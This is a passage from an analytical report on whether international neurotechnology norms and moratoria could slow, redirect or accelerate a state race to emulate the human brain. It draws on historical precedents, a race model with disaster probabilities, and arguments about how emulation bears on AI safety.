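The OECD and UNESCO each adopted a text on artificial intelligence before their neurotechnology recommendations. The OECD's AI principles date from May 2019, seven months before its neurotechnology Recommendation. Under these principles, AI should be transparent, secure, accountable and respectful of human rights. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, when the United States was not a member.

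Both texts have influenced what governments write. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which defines an "AI system" in words very close to the OECD's. UNESCO's help to more than 80 countries may have had wider effects, especially where officials were starting from nothing. Some companies also disclose a little more than they otherwise might. In 2025, about twenty organisations, including OpenAI and Google, filed voluntary reports on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme that the OECD runs.

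Evidence about what leading states built is much thinner. There is no well-known case of the United States or China cancelling, delaying or redesigning an AI system because of either text. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. That growth did not visibly slow after the principles appeared. A project that officials quietly dropped would leave few traces, so some effect could have escaped notice, but it can't have been large.

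This is a slightly unfair test, since neither text called for building less AI. The OECD's principles encourage governments to invest in AI research, much as its neurotechnology Recommendation promotes research on the brain. UNESCO's text is a fairer test because it says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined the consensus, but its police kept using facial recognition on an enormous scale. The European Union banned some kinds of social scoring, but through a binding law with fines, and its governments had shown little desire to use social scoring anyway.

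Of the four fields, AI is probably the best guide to how the neurotechnology texts would fare in a race, because the same organisations issued the same kind of non-binding text about a technology that the two most likely rivals consider vital. American controls on chip exports, which no ethics recommendation called for, affected what China could build far more than those texts did.

### A proposed moratorium on brain implants

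Some experts want to go further than the OECD and UNESCO have. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) propose that governments keep brain implants for healthy people off the market for now. Each implant would first have to pass a "Mental Impact Assessment", a set of studies testing whether it harms users' thinking and emotions under realistic conditions. The moratorium would last until this assessment had been developed, which could take years, and until governments had settled other questions, such as whether a company can own a device that has become part of someone's body. Bublitz and colleagues would ban these implants for children altogether.

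They concede that moratoria have "a mixed track record" and that some have failed in practice or needlessly held back innovation. Their example of success is the prohibition on editing the human germline. The example is reasonable, but it makes their proposal look more promising than it should, because germline editing has attracted few customers and little money. By contrast, Neuralink, one of the companies they have in mind, has raised more than a billion dollars and wants eventually to sell implants to the general population.

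A restriction can affect people it wasn't meant for, as the European Union showed in 2022 when it put non-medical brain-stimulation devices that need no surgery into its highest risk class. The class also covered research devices, and neuroscientists protested fiercely. Bublitz and colleagues try to avoid this problem and keep the burden of their moratorium as small as possible by exempting medical implants, which make up most of the field. They see no pressing need for the rest.

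They also acknowledge that neurotechnology has become part of a "global technological arms race", and think countries would be more likely to adopt the measures if they could agree on a common position. They find some encouragement in China's 2024 guidelines, which call for moderation and strict regulation of non-medical devices, but American rules are more liberal. They also report that UNESCO's negotiators could not resolve their differences over using neurotechnology to enhance healthy people.

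The moratorium would not apply to the test programme, which doesn't implant or sell anything. It also wouldn't stop an army from putting implants in its own soldiers, because that does not place a product on a market. It would probably affect emulation only indirectly, by limiting the supply of recordings from living human brains, which researchers badly need. One implant company, Synchron, talks of "population-level neural data collection", and the moratorium would keep healthy customers out of that population. Patients with medical implants would still supply the rest of the data.

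### How emulation compares

Four features go with restraint in these cases, and emulation does badly on all of them.

| | Cloned or edited babies | Embryos past 14 days | Biological weapons | AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Very low so far | None | High, to Soviet leaders | Very high | Potentially very high |
| Would a secret breach pay? | Rarely | No | Yes | Often | Yes |
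| Professional agreement on a limit | Strong, but weakening | Strong, though many want a later limit | Strong in public | Weak | No agreed limit |
| National law | Bans in many countries | Binding in Britain and elsewhere | Bans, which a state can break in secret | Partial | Mostly indirect, through rules on tissue and data |
| Outcome | One publicised breach, then tighter law | The limit held | A vast secret programme | Little sign of restraint | Not yet tested |

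The table cannot show which feature matters most, because low value, professional agreement and national law occur together in the cases of cloning and embryo research. The therapeutic cloning vote suggests that value matters a great deal, since governments that wanted the research declined to be restrained even by a text they had spent four years negotiating. The value of emulation depends on what officials believe. If they come to believe that emulations would be too expensive to run, emulation could look more like cloning, at least until chips get cheaper.

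National law has worked in these cases when a government enforced it against people acting without its permission. China could jail He Jiankui because he was one of them. The Soviet government would not have prosecuted Biopreparat, which was following its orders. An emulation programme would also be following government orders, so a domestic ban would need courts or legislators willing to enforce it against their own defence ministry.

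Researchers could do more to change professional agreement than any other feature. A limit for emulation would have to be as easy to apply as the 14-day rule, and it could be based on volume. Journals and funders could agree, for example, not to support mapping more than ten cubic centimetres of any one human brain without special review. That is about ten thousand times the largest sample so far and less than one per cent of a brain, so the limit would not constrain anyone for years, much as the 14-day rule did not at first. Universities and hospitals might well respect the limit once it began to constrain them. A defence ministry would have less reason to, though it would still have to recruit scientists who had grown used to the limit.

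## Would the norms slow a race, redirect it or speed it up?

There is no known race to emulate the human brain, so nobody has observed how neurotechnology norms affect one. The evidence comes from other research that governments or scientists have tried to restrict. In several of those cases, the restriction delayed the work, which then moved elsewhere. Whether emulation would follow the same pattern is conjecture.

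### What could cost a programme time

Ethics review and new consent forms delay a programme only if other work has to wait for them. The institute in the test programme could deal with both while engineers were still building its microscopes. Delaying the programme would take an outright refusal, or an order to stop once the microscopes were running.

The effect of losing public money is better documented. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years, and elite universities and researchers with foreign partners later made up much of it. California's voters also approved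 $3 billion of state funding in 2004. If research councils wrote UNESCO's consent rules into their grants, civilian emulation work might decline similarly, but a programme with a defence budget would not, and might even find hiring easier.

Scientists could have more influence than funders, because so few people can do this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that aimed to simulate the brain and had a planned budget of about €1 billion. By the following spring, the project had dissolved its executive committee. But the protesters objected mainly to its science and management, and the project continued until 2023.

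Scientists who believe they are in a race may be less willing to quit. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb, but hardly any of his colleagues followed him.

A scientist who stayed could report a breach instead. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. He spent 18 years in prison, and Israel kept its weapons. The public would learn about the test programme from a similar leak, but so would the rival state, which might respond by spending more.

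Stigma might work more slowly and more widely. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, its author says that treaties, professional norms and social disapproval could together significantly delay dangerous AI research, partly by making people afraid to share their ideas. The researcher Steven Byrnes finds this extremely unlikely. He points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and that researchers easily convince themselves and others that risky work serves safety. Byrnes is thinking of people who publish papers about toy models, but emulation takes a large staff and a lot of visible equipment, so stigma has a better chance of delaying it.

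### Where the work would go

Moving the work to animals would be easiest, since most of it already uses animals and the norms hardly cover animal research. Stricter rules on human tissue would give a state another reason to perfect its methods on mice first, though a careful programme would do that anyway.

Monkey research has already moved between countries. Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist in the German city of Tübingen, stopped his monkey experiments after a campaign by animal-rights activists. In 2020 he announced that he was moving to a new primate research centre in Shanghai. He left because of the activists and a criminal case that ended without a conviction, not because of an international recommendation, but his move shows that at least one senior brain researcher was willing to change continents to keep working.

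Norms might also push research into private firms. Flourish, a startup that wants to learn from the brain to build better AI, has reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Investors valued it at $2.5 billion, and it is reverse-engineering real neurons in the hope of running AI on about as much power as a laptop uses (Tech Times, 2026, *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish*). Flourish is not trying to copy a person, and there is no sign that norms pushed its founders out of universities. But a firm with that much money does not need a research council's grants, so it can avoid the conditions attached to them.

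Defence ministries can also change suppliers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. An emulation programme would have fewer suppliers to choose from, at least at first.

A government might also switch to a different imaging technique. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Logan Collins of Washington University about imaging expanded brain tissue with a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. He suggested that a single beamline could image a whole human brain in about a year, though images sharp enough to trace neurons might take longer. Many synchrotrons belong to national laboratories. If the method worked, a state could scan brains at a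 facility it already owned instead of ordering 16,000 microscopes, so suppliers would see far fewer signs of the project.

### What shared data does to a race

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations both encourage research funding and data sharing, so they promote access to the data that every contestant is short of.

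Work on the fruit fly shows how quickly data can spread. An academic consortium published a complete map of a female fly's brain in 2024, and Eon Systems used it to build its simulated fly within two years. According to Nexithon Technologies, the larger map released in September lets anyone run a fly's whole nervous system at home. A military laboratory could also build simulations from these maps.

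Neuroscientists shared their maps long before UNESCO had a text on the subject, and there is no evidence that they did so because of the OECD's recommendation. Sharing them clearly speeds up the field, but the norms would speed it up only if they led to more openness or more funding than there would have been without them.

Supporters of openness can reply that it lowers suspicion. Stanford has publicly announced its "digital twin" project, including its plan to collect data over five years, and The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Analysts in a rival state can read this and worry less. Open data also make a secret lead harder to hold, because a state can get ahead only through what it withholds.

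This is a good reason for civilian projects to be open, but it doesn't stop the defence ministry in the test programme from downloading everyone else's data and publishing nothing. Reassuring information also doesn't always slow a race. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet lead in long-range missiles, which had alarmed Washington for years, did not exist. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles.

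Researchers disagree about openness. At the workshop, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety, stressed that some technical insights about emulation should stay confidential. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods and open-source software, but only if people can secure the computers that run emulations. Otherwise, openness may make emulation more dangerous.

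### A model of racing and caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a mathematical model of a race to build AI, which they say can also apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team in the model has a random capability between zero and a maximum. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precautions, and otherwise ends in disaster.

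A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best, given what it expects the others to do.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its level of precautions equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner takes only 20% of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, it takes 60%, and the chance falls to 40%.

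The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest, but governments usually know something about their own programmes, so the last two columns are more useful. Transparency between the teams makes the race safer in the second row, where they are less hostile, but more dangerous in the third, where they are bitter enemies and skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which might help lower enmity.

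Sharing technique also narrows the lead. If openness halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be exactly as careful as before. Displacement can make disaster more likely by adding teams. With full information, and enmity and maximum capability both set to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

The model may overstate how readily states would follow norms in a real race. A careless team in the model endangers itself, which gives it some reason to take precautions even while racing. Consent rules, however, protect donors and their families, and breaking them doesn't make an emulation any more likely to go wrong for the state that built it. The model fits a rule requiring thorough animal testing much better.

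### Twelve months ahead

Armstrong and colleagues leave out treaties and recommendations, but a simpler example with invented numbers can show what happens when only one side follows them. Suppose State A is on course to finish 12 months before State B, and complying with the norms would delay either state by nine months.

| | A starts 12 months ahead | A starts 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither complies | A wins by 12 months | A wins by 6 months |
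| Only A complies | A wins by 3 months | B wins by 3 months |
| Only B complies | A wins by 21 months | A wins by 15 months |
| Both comply | A wins by 12 months, nine months later | A wins by 6 months, nine months later |

With a 12-month lead, A can comply alone and still win. With a six-month lead, it would lose the race by complying alone, so it has a reason to defect. If both states comply, the order doesn't change and both finish nine months later.

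B's promise is also more credible when B is far behind. If A starts 12 months ahead and keeps to the agreement, B loses by three months even if it cheats. If A starts only six months ahead, cheating would let B win a race it would otherwise lose, and A, knowing this, might cheat first.

In practice, A would not know its own lead. If it thought any lead from zero to 18 months was equally likely, it would put its chance of losing the race by complying alone at 50%. Uneven adherence makes this worse, because once the United States leaves UNESCO, each rival will probably be subject to only one of the two recommendations. Each government could then reasonably think it was the only one being asked to wait.

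Shortening the delay from compliance would help, but only up to a point. If complying delayed A by two months instead of nine, A could comply alone with any lead longer than two months. But it would also finish only two months later, so the norm would barely slow the race. A norm could delay a programme by years only if both states complied or one state were years ahead.

The example assumes that complying burdens both states equally, though a government that can rewrite its own consent law by decree would be burdened less. It also assumes that A's published results don't help B catch up. And it considers only who finishes first, though the value of a three-month lead depends on how fast emulations run. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines emulations that think a thousand times faster than people, which would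 turn a four-year lead into four thousand years of thinking time. At that speed, a three-month lead would provide 250 years of thinking time. At five times human speed, which is about the limit according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, it would provide 15 months.

### Would a slower race be safer?

One reason to slow a race is that emulation could make crises more dangerous. ORF (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, warns that digital minds in military systems could make decisions faster than people. That would leave people less time to think and make it harder to establish who was responsible, which could make escalation more likely.

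However, if Eckersley and Sandberg are right that emulation is safer if it arrives early, norms that slow it could do harm. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist from the start. Norms on human tissue make the reverse order more likely, because they slow the scanning of people while research on how neurons work continues in mice.

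In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios to explore when emulation might arrive. Of the scenarios where it did, half had it arriving before 2064. In 56% of scenarios, computing power was the last requirement met. The world would then have plenty of warning, because researchers would emulate smaller animals first. In 35%, neuroscience came last. A breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after everyone had stopped watching the field, and computers would already be cheap. In about a quarter of the scenarios where scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars would be enough to run several billion emulations or more. Sandberg is unsure how plausible the most extreme cases are and says to treat the predictions with great caution.

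Neurotechnology norms delay the biology but not the chips, so in principle they make a sudden arrival of emulations more likely. How much more likely depends heavily on the length of the delay. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, a nine-month delay would cut the cost of running emulations when they arrived by about 23%, and a ten-year delay would cut it by about 97%. The risk of a sudden arrival is therefore a serious objection to a long moratorium but a weak one to better consent forms.

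*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reaches the opposite conclusion about slowing down, even though its author thinks a finished human emulation could be very good for humanity. The author expects researchers to learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole person, and expects AI companies to use those discoveries to build more powerful AI that nobody knows how to control. The paper argues that projects are much more likely to stall than to finish, so the usual result would be more dangerous AI and no emulation. The author doubts that a secret project could prevent leaks, and also admits that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far.

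Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the emulation researcher Randal Koene concluded that emulation research may not help AI very much. In principle, researchers could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, but they will probably have to use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. According to the net-harm post, this makes the result both more useful to AI companies and less human.

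Byrnes agrees that projects aiming at full emulation are probably harmful, but he defends mapping the brain's connections. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that these maps would reveal more about the brain's motivations than about how it learns. Understanding the circuits behind compassion, for example, might help people design AI that cares about them. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want better maps of the deep structures involved in reward and self-control, which existing partial maps leave out.

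If Byrnes is right, the norms slow the wrong research. They restrict the mapping of human brains, which he thinks would help, but barely restrict the animal research that could show AI companies how neurons learn.

Some people want to speed up emulation for safety reasons. Salamon argues that emulations would be a relatively familiar kind of mind with human values, so people could prepare safeguards before they arrived. Emulated researchers might then develop advanced AI more carefully than biological researchers in a hurry would. She does not think emulation would be a stable stopping point, because emulated researchers could also build advanced AI faster. She is least sure that emulation can arrive before advanced AI, since better chips, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. Participants in the 2023 workshop considered the same strategy and set similar conditions,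 including that advanced AI should not arrive very soon and that faster work on emulation should not create new risks.

A state race is a bad setting for this plan. The first emulations would belong to a government in a hurry, which might choose them for loyalty and test them poorly. One commenter on the net-harm post adds that people in very unequal societies have rarely treated the weak well, and that enhanced emulations could be far more powerful than everyone else. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, found that one of the two biggest uncertainties was whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They thought moderate cooperation most likely. So even someone who wants emulation soon has reason to support norms that encourage cooperation and careful testing.

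### If advanced AI comes first

All these arguments may matter less than they seem to, because AI could reach human level well before anyone emulates a person. Saad (2025) contrasts AI companies' impressive progress with modest progress on emulation, which he thinks may not be feasible for decades. Byrnes wrote in the same 2023 essay that people worried about AI, himself included, had traditionally seen achieving emulation first as "desirable but unrealistic".

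*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further, predicting that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. Its author also doubts that they would be more trustworthy than AI. The post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, which makes the net-harm argument less alarming.

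A government that accepted this view would have little reason to race. It could spend its $100 billion on AI and get its engineers sooner. The leader in AI would probably lead in emulation as well, because emulation needs the same chips and Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains. A state that was behind in AI would therefore be unlikely to catch up through emulation.

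A government might still want the memories of a particular dead scientist or spy, or trust a copy of a loyal official more than a machine. The biggest exception would be an international agreement to stop developing more powerful AI. According to the post, a global moratorium is the main case in which early investment in emulation could be worthwhile. States could see the same opportunity, and if the agreement didn't cover emulation, successfully limiting AI might start a race to copy brains.

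Advanced AI could also make emulation much faster to develop. The post estimates that development would then take at least about a year, mostly because of physical work that more intelligence can't eliminate. Nine months of ethics review hardly matters in a two-decade programme, but it would make a one-year programme 75% longer, so governments would be much more tempted to skip it. But they might not mind waiting, because they would already have AI that could do most of the work they wanted emulations for.
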